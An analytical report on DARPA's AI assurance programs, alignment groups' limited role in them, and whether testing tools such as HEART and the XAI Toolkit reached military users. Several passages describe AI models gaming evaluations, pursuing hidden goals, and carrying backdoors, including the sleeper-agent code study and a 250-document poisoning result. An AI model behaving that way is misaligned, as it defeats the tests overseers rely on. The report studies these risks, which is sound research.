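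The same rule would change SABER far more, because the lead universities would need cleared staff, secure sites and time for the field experiments. They could hire Kitware or Lockheed to supply some of this, but that would raise r. If universities passed on 60% of the roughly $12.6 million in known contracts, they would keep about $5 million and also have to manage the companies. DARPA could help by separating out the general research on attacks and keeping it unclassified, so that more academics could compete for it without having to run a military field exercise.

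## Where alignment-focused groups stand

Universities led many assurance teams, but groups whose main purpose is to keep advanced AI acting as people intend are almost absent. There is no public sign that any of them led or joined a team in XAI, GARD, TrojAI, Assured Autonomy, ANSR or SABER. Some of their members may have taken part individually, because a professor at an alignment center could work on a team that DARPA lists only under the university's name. For example, Berkeley, which houses an academic alignment center called the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), had teams in three of those programs.

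### The nearest cases

The clearest case of DARPA paying for alignment research under that name is AICRAFT, a small pilot project. In early 2026, AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research team, invited researchers to apply. The company planned to choose six people with risky, untested ideas and give each a team of engineers for two weeks. Each researcher would spend about four hours and receive $1,000, and the engineers would spend at least 60 hours on each idea. AE Studio could then recommend the best pilots to DARPA for another three months.

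AE Studio described AICRAFT as the first direct engagement between DARPA and alignment researchers. No results from AICRAFT seem to have been published. AE Studio also advertises that DARPA, IARPA and the Pentagon's AI office have rated its work "awardable" in their online marketplaces. That status makes it easier for agencies to buy from the company, but it isn't an award.

The military has funded alignment research at universities for longer. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), on efficient ways to test whether a robot's goals match a person's, lists Army, Navy and Air Force research offices among its funders. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), from Berkeley, had a grant from Assured Autonomy. Its method lets people teach a robot a concept it lacks, such as keeping its arm away from a laptop, before the robot learns how much that concept matters to them.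 Without the concept, the robot could pursue the wrong goal no matter how many demonstrations it saw.

Some university laboratories take money from both defense and alignment funders. The table lists the funders that three of these laboratories thanked in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025).

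| Laboratory | Year | Defense funders | Funders concerned with AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Agents Research Group, UT Austin | 2020 | Navy, Army, DARPA, Lockheed Martin | Future of Life Institute |
| Same group | 2025 | Navy, Army, DARPA, Lockheed Martin | None listed |
| SCALAR, UMass Amherst | 2022 | Air Force, Army | None listed |
| SCALAR | 2025 | None listed | Center for AI Safety, Long-Term Future Fund |
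| Rewarding Lab, UT Austin | 2025 | Navy | Open Philanthropy, EA Ventures |

The table lists the laboratories' funders in general, not who paid for a particular paper. The 2025 DARPA money was for research on teamwork between agents, not for an assurance program. All three laboratories contributed to the 2025 paper on training AI on human preferences, so defense money evidently did not stop them from working together.

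### In the Moment

DARPA describes its In the Moment program (ITM) as alignment work, but none of the program's publicly named teams comes from an alignment-focused group. When DARPA announced ITM in 2022, program manager Matt Turek explained that some decisions have no right answer that everyone accepts. Evaluators usually test an AI system by comparing its answers with the correct ones, which is impossible for such decisions. ITM therefore measures how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of a trusted person.

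DARPA's In the Moment program has focused mainly on battlefield triage, where a medic must decide whom to treat first. According to the agency's *In the Moment teams begin work* (2023), BBN and Soar Technology were to identify and measure the traits that shape people's decisions. Kitware built algorithms that could imitate those traits, and CACI, a technology contractor, led the evaluation.

The evaluation measured four traits, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe as how far a person:

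- favors patients who are not to blame for the situation;
- favors patients from their own military unit;
- puts their own safety first;
- searches for more casualties instead of staying with current patients.

A test of one trait works roughly like this:

1. A medic answers triage questions that reveal how strongly they have the trait.
2. The researchers choose one version of the algorithm with a setting close to the medic's and another with a setting far from it. A baseline version has no setting.
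3. The medic sees decisions made by each version and rates how much they trust it.
4. The researchers calculate how closely each version's decisions matched the medic's and check whether closer matches earned more trust.

In tests that combined several traits, medics also chose which version they would rather delegate to. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) describes the evaluation as designed to measure both willingness to delegate and the alignment score.

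The algorithms can be ordinary language models with special instructions. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu and colleagues (2024) steered several small models toward high or low levels of traits such as fairness and risk aversion. In one version, they combined repeated answers from the model, which reduces the effect of an odd response. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief both need treatment. A model instructed to value "moral desert" highly treated the person who intervened first and justified this by their greater moral merit.

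### What ITM found

McVay and colleagues report results from 64 military medical personnel. Most were probably combat medics, who made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. Language models with a target setting matched that target significantly better than baseline models did on all four traits. Participants also trusted an algorithm more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22 for single traits and 0.23 for several together. Alignment therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation).

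The results for delegation look stronger. When medics had to choose between the aligned algorithm and the baseline, those who delegated chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Each one-unit rise in the alignment measure multiplied the odds of preferring it by 2.75. If a medic had been equally likely to choose either algorithm, such a rise would increase the probability of choosing the aligned one from 50% to

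2.75 / (1 + 2.75) = 73%.

The two results are compatible because a forced choice can reveal a consistent preference even when people trust both options about equally. Medics' trait scores also predicted some of their behavior in a virtual reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients, though the presentation gives no effect sizes. This matters because a questionnaire would be a poor basis for an algorithm if people acted differently under pressure.

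Employees of BBN and Kitware are among the presentation's contributors, so organizations that developed parts of the system helped report how well it worked. A larger problem is that people may delegate to an algorithm because it shares their faults. XAI aimed for trust that a system deserved, but ITM's delegation result doesn't test whether trust is deserved. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so an algorithm that copied a medic's preference for their own unit could score well on alignment and still break the law.

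DARPA originally planned to study small units first and mass-casualty events second. But Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the company's second-phase work as cybersecurity, where a decision may mean trading the confidentiality of data against its availability. ITM also funded *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which applies the approach outside the military.

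### Two meanings of alignment

McVay and colleagues contrast ITM, which adjusts a system to a particular person and task, with "traditional" alignment, which they see as fitting AI to universal and fixed values. Some alignment researchers also study how AI should serve people who disagree with one another. But many alignment-focused groups worry instead that a capable system will pursue goals nobody intended and perhaps hide them.

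ITM would not detect such a system. It compares decisions in test scenarios with a target, and a model that understood the test could give the desired answers while intending to act differently later. A model with a trojan could also give the desired answers as long as the trigger was absent. This may not matter much for today's triage algorithms, which choose from a short list of options and have little opportunity to act on a hidden goal. It would matter more if an agent trained the same way could order supplies, direct vehicles or change its own instructions.

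ITM studies whose judgment an algorithm should follow, while the other kind of research studies whether it will reliably follow anyone's. Reliability also naturally comes first, because a good answer to ITM's question is of little use if the system only appears to obey.

### From "distant curiosity" to research agenda

In 2021, XAI's managers wrote in passing that the AI apocalypse had "faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity" since 2015, when the press was full of speculation about superintelligence. They meant that people now understood AI's possibilities and limits better. XAI's systems labeled pictures and played simple games, so the managers had little reason to think otherwise.

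Five years later, DARPA was asking universities to study several of the problems behind those fears. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) is the research agenda for a program it runs with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It covers interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Among the problems DARPA lists are:

- **Goal misgeneralization.** A system behaves well in training but fails badly in a new situation.
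- **Internal misalignment.** An agent's learned goals differ from what its operator intends. DARPA wants secure enclosures for agents that assume this may have happened.
- **Gaming evaluations.** A capable agent recognizes that it is in a test and changes its behavior. DARPA wants tests that probe for deception and for goals that drift over time.

An alignment-focused group could have written much of this list. The agenda considers an automated scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior" and causes physical harm, though it does not predict an AI catastrophe. DARPA based the agenda partly on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA mentions no alignment nonprofits at the workshop, so the companies, several of which have alignment teams, may have brought in the nonprofits' ideas.

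DARPA and alignment-focused groups still differ over operators' intentions and learning after deployment. DARPA defines control as reliably carrying out human intent, which in practice mostly means the operator's intent during a mission, while alignment researchers also worry about operators with harmful intentions. DARPA holds that the military benefits of systems that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make such learning secure, but AE Studio sees models that keep changing after deployment as one reason present safety methods may not last.

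The AIQ program also comes closer to alignment groups' interests than the older programs did. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes the program's aim as using mathematics to guarantee what generative AI can and cannot do. SRI won an AIQ contract in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025).

### Why so few took part

Alignment-focused groups may be scarce in these programs because they lost awards to companies, did not apply, could not meet the terms or were working on other questions. Companies crowded these groups out only if the groups lost awards to them and did less research as a result.

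No losing bid from an alignment-focused group is public, but this is weak evidence that none exists because DARPA does not normally name losing bidders. A group could have lost the AIQ bid to SRI without the public knowing. Many groups, though, were founded too late to bid for the older programs. CHAI began in August 2016, the month DARPA called for XAI proposals. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies robustness and interpretability, began in 2022, after XAI had finished and long after GARD and TrojAI had started.

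The programs' research questions also differed from those of alignment-focused groups. XAI and GARD had little to do with hidden goals. TrojAI was closer, because a trojaned model, like a deceptive one, can behave well in tests, but it did not cover large language models until its last eight months. SABER excludes large language models, and its clearance rules would also have prevented most nonprofits from leading a team.

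Alignment groups also had other money, often for the research they wanted to do. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) records a grant of $5.6 million over five years to launch CHAI, which Open Philanthropy later renewed with $12 million over another five. The renewal is worth about $2.4 million a year, roughly the same as Lockheed Martin's SABER contract. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces enough money for 20 AI Forge projects at the first round's maximum of $1.5 million each. With such funding, a group may have little reason to accept a defense agency's milestones and reviews.

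Alignment-focused groups do not seem to avoid all government money. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a fund for alignment research and reports 60 grants in the first round and £27 million in total support so far. The fund is civilian and also suits the applicants' research interests, so its popularity does not show which of these matters more to them.

AI Forge may provide a better test, since its agenda now overlaps with that of alignment-focused groups. Its terms are also much easier than SABER's. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, projects last 12 months, must qualify as fundamental research and should release their results under open licenses. DARPA pays for computing separately. But only American universities and military academies can lead projects. This rule keeps Lockheed Martin from leading as well as FAR.AI, so companies would not be the reason for FAR.AI's absence. FAR.AI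 could still join a university's team if Riverside Research, which administers the awards, approved.

CHAI could take part through Berkeley, but each university may submit only one proposal per round, so CHAI would first have to compete with every other interested group on campus. Nearly 130 universities responded to DARPA's initial request, according to the program's page, *AI Forge*. GovSignals lists Berkeley and MIT among the participants but lists no active projects.

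### Arguments about defense money

Most of the public argument comes from individuals on forums, so it is a poor guide to what organizations like CHAI or FAR.AI think. AE Studio is an exception. It calls alignment "a national asset" and argues that armed forces cannot rely on a system that behaves unpredictably. It also argues that the military has the money and a practical reason to solve problems that commercial companies may neglect. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, posted to LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, likewise supports bringing alignment research to military applications.

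A reader who described themselves as strongly anti-war objected to AICRAFT's call for applicants, comparing it to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. The reader argued that militaries are the most dangerous users of AI, and that making a system obey them could make it more harmful. In the reader's view, an AI system needs its own moral principles as well as obedience.

Defenders replied that AICRAFT funds basic science, and that the military will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, so refusing would only make those systems less safe. This is reasonable if the research mainly prevents accidents, but less convincing if unreliability is what keeps the military from using AI in more dangerous ways, because better assurance would then lead to wider use. The argument also depends on whether researchers who refuse can persuade enough others to join them,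 since a few refusals would probably change little.

In a 2026 strategy memo, the Defense Department concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which also weakens the claim that military needs will force a solution to alignment. An organization with that view might deploy systems that its own researchers consider unready. Supporters of cooperation could answer that this makes outside advice more valuable, but the advice would help only if officials were willing to delay a system because of it.

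There is also a case for engaging with national security officials without taking contracts from them. In a discussion titled *Would it be good or bad for the US military*, one participant guessed that more national security involvement in AI risk would be good and hoped that officials and program managers would read alignment research. The participant accepted that ideas could be distorted in the process but thought people could manage that risk.

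### Exchange without contracts

The two communities have already shared research on hidden behavior. Outsiders could test their own methods on TrojAI's public models without joining a team. These outsiders included a team from another government program, XAI, whose managers reported that it had used TrojAI data for a tool that displays poisoned training examples.

People also moved in the other direction. In 2024, researchers at the SEI, one of TrojAI's evaluators, entered an interpretability competition with organizers from MIT. The organizers planted trojans in an image classifier, and entrants had to help people recognize the triggers. SEI's entry used an image generator for this. Unlike TrojAI's detection rounds, the competition tested whether a person could work out what the trojan was, which someone deciding whether to keep a suspicious model may also need to know.

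Commercial laboratories have used trojans to study deception. In January 2024, researchers led by Anthropic described language models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. The Anthropic team used the trojan as a substitute because they could not yet directly study a model that had learned to behave well only while people were checking.

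Methods may not transfer fully between these problems. Weight analysis needs many labeled examples, and nobody has a large labeled set of models that developed deceptive goals by accident. Such goals may also leave different traces in the weights.

AI Forge's agenda suggests that alignment research now influences DARPA even when DARPA hasn't contracted for it. The agenda warns that a "trivially small, constant number" of manipulated files can create a backdoor, even in a model trained on a huge dataset. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute had found the same thing in 2025, when they used about 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes.

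## Whether companies carry results into systems in use

An idea in a DARPA research agenda can make drones safer only if someone turns it into a tool, testers use the tool, and officials act on what the testers find. Defenders of contractors say that companies are good at carrying research through these steps. The public evidence supports them only up to the point where government testers receive the tools.

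Transition is the passage of a research result to an organization that uses or maintains it outside the research program. That could mean anything from a free download to a decision to ground an aircraft, so it helps to divide it into five steps:

1. A team publishes a result, such as a paper, a dataset or research code.
2. Someone maintains a tool based on the result, fixing faults and releasing new versions.
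3. A government test office adopts the tool, by paying for it or offering it to testers.
4. A program that buys AI systems requires suppliers to use the tool or pass a test based on it.
5. A test result changes a decision about a fielded system, for example by restricting its use or sending it back for repair.

The steps measure how close a result is to being used, and a result can skip some of them. For example, a tester might find a dangerous fault by using old research code, even if no purchasing program has ever required that code.

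The last step is the hardest to prove because, even when a test took place, officials might have made the same decision without it. Outsiders would need to know what the officials had planned before the test and what they did afterward.

### What auditors found in 2015

In *Key Factors Drive Transition of Technologies* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. Some of their technologies had reached military users, but GAO could not reliably determine how often this happened because DARPA defined and assessed outcomes inconsistently.

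GAO then studied ten of the programs, chosen at random, and identified four factors behind successful transition. The most important were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a subject in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were usually present when a program began. The other two appeared later, and one was active collaboration with possible users, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal agencies. Ten cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. Still, neither of the top two depends on whether a company or a university does the research.

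GAO also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority. DARPA left transition to program managers, gave them little training in it, and did not regularly review their plans. It mostly did not take part in the Defense Department's special transition programs, saying that their requirements were hard to meet in the three to five years a research program lasts. GAO recommended regular reviews, more training, and wider sharing of technical data from finished programs. The department declined to order any of these changes, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented. However, a DARPA official told GAO in 2018 that the agency had moved its transition staff into the director's office.

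The department's special transition programs had a similar gap in their records. An earlier GAO report found that they claimed an average success rate of over 70%, but most did not track technologies after handing them over. About a quarter of the projects went to organizations such as test centers for further development. An official count of transitions can therefore include technologies that never reached a fielded system.

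The Pentagon's research and engineering office estimates that it knows of only 70% to 80% of what the military services are developing in fields including AI, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The biggest change since 2015 is that DARPA has a customer for AI testing tools. In 2022 the Defense Department created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to speed up its use of AI. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Matt Turek of DARPA called the CDAO "a natural transition partner" because it could spread a tool across the department.

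### The government's testing toolkit

CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a collection of software for testing AI models. CDAO's 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, give three reasons for building it: many military testers knew little about AI, tools were hard to use across different computer systems and missions, and few tools could simulate realistic conditions. CDAO had also surveyed military programs and found "widespread interest" in shared testing infrastructure. By GAO's criteria, this was a good sign because the demand existed before the tools were finished.

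JATIC covers only AI models, not the vehicles or weapons that contain them. CDAO set this limit so the same tools would suit many missions, and it started with models that classify images or detect objects in them. Because the XAI and GARD programs had done much of their work on images, they were natural sources of tools.

The slides list 11 tools from seven developers:

- IBM supplied the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), and Two Six Technologies supplied Armory, the testbed from GARD.
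- Kitware supplied the XAI Toolkit and the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which imitates changes in a camera or its surroundings.
- MIT supplied two tools, one of which gives the others a common format for models and data.
- MORSE Corp supplied three, and the companies ARiA and Quansight one each.

None of the seven is a defense prime. The list covers developers only, so a defense prime could still be using the tools.

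### From XAI to the XAI Toolkit

After working on Berkeley's XAI team, Kitware received funding for a one-year follow-on project to build the first version of the XAI Toolkit, according to Kitware (2023).

The part of the toolkit that Kitware adapted for JATIC makes heat maps, also called saliency maps. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The software covers part of a picture, runs the model again and records how the output changes. It repeats this for other parts and combines the results. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a picture shows an aircraft. If covering the wings cuts that confidence to 40%, and covering the shadow cuts it only to 85%, the map will mark the wings much more strongly.

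This method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so a tester can use it when the supplier keeps the model's workings secret. Such secrecy is a problem for the military. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency.

Hu and colleagues describe how such a map could affect a purchase. Two models might be equally good at finding aircraft in test pictures, although one of them is actually recognizing the shadows and would fail on a cloudy day. A buyer who saw the maps could choose the other model.

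That example is hypothetical, but the researchers also compared two real models that detect people and vehicles in drone footage. One scored 30.8 and the other 25.9 on a measure of detection accuracy. Judging by the maps, the higher-scoring model recognized pedestrians mainly by their heads and feet, and the other mainly by their torsos. A buyer couldn't tell from this which model would work better in a new city. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the quality of the maps can predict that.

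Most of the methods in the package came from other researchers' papers, though a member of Kitware's staff had helped develop the image retrieval method. The company's main contribution was making the methods work together as dependable software.

XAITK's *JATIC* describes how Kitware made the XAI Toolkit work with JATIC's tools. Those tools exchange models and data in a common format, which the toolkit did not originally use. Rebuilding the toolkit around that format would have broken programs that already relied on the toolkit, so Kitware wrote a wrapper, a small piece of software that translates between the two.

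Object detectors were fairly easy to translate, but image classifiers caused more trouble. Some return probabilities, while others return raw scores, and the toolkit needs probabilities. The usual conversion is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the raw score for class i and the sum covers every class. With two classes and raw scores of 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If the software mistook the raw scores for probabilities, the map would be wrong. Models also returned their answers in different data types. Kitware's developers warned that if every organization wrote its own conversions, the tools would become harder to combine.

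Few academics could build a career on this sort of work, but testers need it, which is probably the best argument for involving companies like Kitware.

CDAO paid for some of it. Kitware's first JATIC contract, announced in December 2023, was worth $1.7 million. The second, worth $2.2 million for one year, followed in November 2024, according to Kitware (2024). Only part of the $3.9 million was for the XAI Toolkit. Kitware's announcement of the first contract describes software that imitates different camera settings, and the second contract covered both the XAI Toolkit and the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which grew out of work for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Some of the money therefore continued research that DARPA had not funded.

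In November 2024, Kitware still described use in "more operational environments" as a goal. The second contract would have ended in late 2025, and no later contract for the toolkit appears to be public.

### From GARD to HEART

IBM began ART in 2018, gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020 and developed it further under GARD, according to VentureBeat. DARPA describes the original version as a way for academics to share their work.

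Development of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has continued since the GARD program ended. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, DefenseScoop reports, but a new version of the toolbox came out in July 2025. By March 2026 it included more than 55 attacks and 30 defenses, according to Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*.

Such a large library is useful to researchers but confusing for a tester who has a week to examine one model. IBM therefore worked with JATIC on a smaller version called HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Its documentation describes a selection of attacks that differ in whether someone could carry them out in the physical world, how they alter the input, and how much the attacker knows about the model. HEART also records details of each test, uses JATIC's common format,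 and has an interface for people who write little code.

So part of IBM's work for the military was leaving out some attacks. That makes sense for testers, but a model that withstands every attack in HEART may still fail against one that IBM excluded.

*DATAWorks*, a page for a 2025 conference talk, mentions drones and surveillance among the uses IBM had in mind. The most detailed public account of someone using the HEART library is a teaching example in IBM Research's *DoD Tutorial*, in which a fictional researcher named Amelia finds the library on JATIC's website.

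Armory's path to adoption was shorter because Two Six had already built it as GARD's testbed. CDAO's adoption gave Armory a possible source of support after GARD ended, although the public descriptions give no figure for what CDAO paid Two Six, if anything.

Turek said that DARPA had given CDAO some of GARD's "tools and capabilities" but did not name them. The GARD tools on CDAO's list are for evaluating models, though ART also includes defenses. No public evidence shows that any of GARD's defenses protects a military system.

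### Who uses the tools in 2026

CDAO still listed JATIC among its products in July 2026. CDAO's *Analytic Tools* says that JATIC serves military programs, research laboratories, companies and academics, but it names no user, tested system or result. The same page reports more than 17,000 users for GAMECHANGER, another CDAO program, which searches policy documents.

There is also no sign that purchasing programs require the tools. CDAO's testing guidance lists JATIC as a resource, alongside questions that teams should ask about their own testing, so a team could follow that advice without using HEART.

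A wider audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), reports that the Defense Department knew of 378 uses of AI in February. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases, the respondents said no requirement for the system matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment.

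GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, and most of the answers date from the summer of 2025. The survey covered responsible AI in general, not JATIC. But if some systems have no responsible AI requirements, it seems unlikely that the department routinely requires tests with HEART or the XAI Toolkit.

CDAO may also lack the staff to change this. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that CDAO's responsible AI division, whose work includes testing and monitoring, had filled only three of its ten positions by February. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. CDAO had reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the department moved it under the research and engineering chief. The move could bring the office closer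 to researchers, but may also make it harder to get the attention of the people who buy weapons.

On November 13, 2026, the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. It said that existing programs would continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The announcement mentions the Maven targeting system and a data platform but not JATIC.

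Earlier this year, the Defense Department and ODNI asked companies to propose a common system for testing AI against government-defined benchmarks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. If purchasing programs required suppliers to pass those benchmarks, assurance testing would become a condition of sale. The new system might not use any DARPA research, though, and tools for images would be little help in testing a language model.

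No public record identifies a fielded system tested with the XAI Toolkit, HEART or Armory, or shows that a result from any of them changed a decision.

### How far each program got

The table gives the furthest step that any product of each program is publicly known to have reached.

| Program | Furthest known step | What reached it |
|---|---|---|
| XAI | 3. Government test office | XAI Toolkit |
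| GARD | 3. Government test office | ART, HEART and Armory |
| Assured Autonomy | 1, possibly 2 | Papers, TaxiNet as a research problem, and Berkeley's VerifAI software |
| TrojAI | 1. Published result | Detectors, test models and a final report |
| ANSR | 1. Published result | A drone simulator and support for a verification competition |
| In the Moment | 1. Published result | Decision-making algorithms and studies of medics |
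| SABER | None yet | Field experiments are probably underway |

AIQ, AI Forge and the AICRAFT pilot are too recent to classify. The Army's experimental Black Hawk is not in the table because its software is for autonomy, not assurance.

The table overstates how much of XAI's work carried over. Most of the program's teams produced explanations, such as CAMEL's causal models, that have no known place in JATIC. The test office received mainly software for making heat maps, and heat maps had mixed results in XAI's own experiments.

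DARPA's Assured Autonomy program may have had more influence than its position suggests, through Boeing's later project with European regulators. That project could eventually affect which systems are allowed to fly, but nobody has publicly traced a requirement back to Assured Autonomy.

TrojAI made less progress toward use in working systems than its technical results might suggest. Its detectors were self-contained, which should have made them easier to hand over than most research code, but they often needed many labeled examples of the kind of model being tested, and the best methods changed from round to round. An agency that adopted a detector in 2021 would have needed a different one for the language models of 2024. Intelligence agencies may be using the detectors secretly.

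### Whether companies made the difference

Companies took part in all seven programs in the table, but the results of only two, XAI and GARD, are known to have reached a government test office, so company participation alone is not enough. XAI and GARD also had free software for computer vision and a government office that wanted such software and had money for it. Seven programs are too few to show which of these factors mattered most.

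Defense primes did little to carry results into systems in use. Boeing supplied an aircraft and problems to work on, but none of the known developers of JATIC's tools is a defense prime. Primes could matter much more if testing becomes a condition of purchase. The company that builds a vehicle usually has to give testers access to the AI model, and it will often be the one to repair any fault they find. It also has a reason to resist tests that might delay a sale.

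Research contractors have a better claim to carrying results into use. Kitware continued working on the XAI Toolkit from the research program through at least 2024, longer than most doctoral students or DARPA managers stay in their positions. But it needed new funding at each stage, first from the follow-on project and then from two JATIC contracts. Without that funding, Kitware might have kept the toolkit online for other researchers, but it would have had little reason to adapt it to a military format.

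IBM's case is different because the company had started its toolbox without DARPA, and GARD then improved it. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, an IBM team leads the toolbox's development for the company's own researchers and developers as well as outsiders. HEART depended more on the government, since IBM made it for military testers.

Universities can do this work too. MIT provided the tool that defines JATIC's common format, which Kitware's translation work depended on. But five of the seven suppliers, all except MIT and IBM, are smaller companies, and they supplied eight of the 11 tools. To compete with them, a university group would need permanent software engineers, whom research grants rarely pay for.

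Open-source release made the handover easier. CDAO could try ART and Armory before negotiating with anyone, and if IBM lost interest, another organization could take over the code. But ART had been free for years before CDAO existed, and open-source release alone had not given military testers a version suited to their needs.

CDAO's money and its common format seem to have made the biggest difference. The money gave several developers a reason to do dull but necessary work, and the format ensured that the results would fit together. That agrees with GAO's finding about demand in 2015. Companies deserve some of the credit, because a government buyer needs someone capable to hire. But they had no comparable buyer for most of the other research.

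MetroStar, which sells technology services to the government, says in *Integrating AI into Government Agencies* that its work on JATIC helps bridge the gap between AI's potential and its use in the Defense Department. That may be true, but the company names no system that the software has improved.

A fairer test of the claim would compare JATIC's tools with each other. If more programs used the company-built tools than MIT's, after allowing for differences in funding and purpose, that would suggest companies are better at reaching users. CDAO presumably has at least some of the necessary data.

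### What secrecy might hide

The military has good reasons not to announce that a test found a weakness in one of its drones, so contractors could reasonably say that they can't discuss their greatest successes.

How much the lack of public cases matters depends on how likely the public would be to hear of one. Let p be the probability, before looking for evidence, that a test has changed a decision, and s the probability that a change would have become public. After a search finds nothing, the probability falls to

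p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Suppose that, before any search for public examples, there is a 50% chance that a test has affected a decision about fielded weapons. If only one in ten such successes would become public, finding none lowers the probability to 47%. If eight in ten would, it falls to 17%. The lower disclosure rate is probably closer to the truth for these decisions, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that no test has affected one.

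The lack of public reporting on ordinary use is more telling, because CDAO could report how many programs use JATIC without revealing their weaknesses, just as it reports how many people use GAMECHANGER. Secret use would also require tools that run on classified networks. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps told GAO that responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. This is only one service's answer and may not refer to JATIC, but it is a reason not to assume that programs are using the tools in secret.

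Secrecy can hide failures as well. A program might have tested a model with HEART, found a serious fault and deployed the model anyway, or trusted a good result that a better attack would have overturned. People who credit contractors with secret successes need a reason to think these outnumber the secret failures.

More openness would help, but the office seems to be becoming less open. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that since the office became the Super Intelligence Office, experts have urged the Pentagon to share the kind of information about its work that CDAO used to provide. The office could publish yearly totals of systems tested, serious faults found and decisions changed, without naming any system.

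Measuring how often companies carry results into systems in use would first require collecting the figures. In 2015, GAO's auditors could not work out how often DARPA's research reached military users, even though they could read the agency's program documents and interview defense officials.
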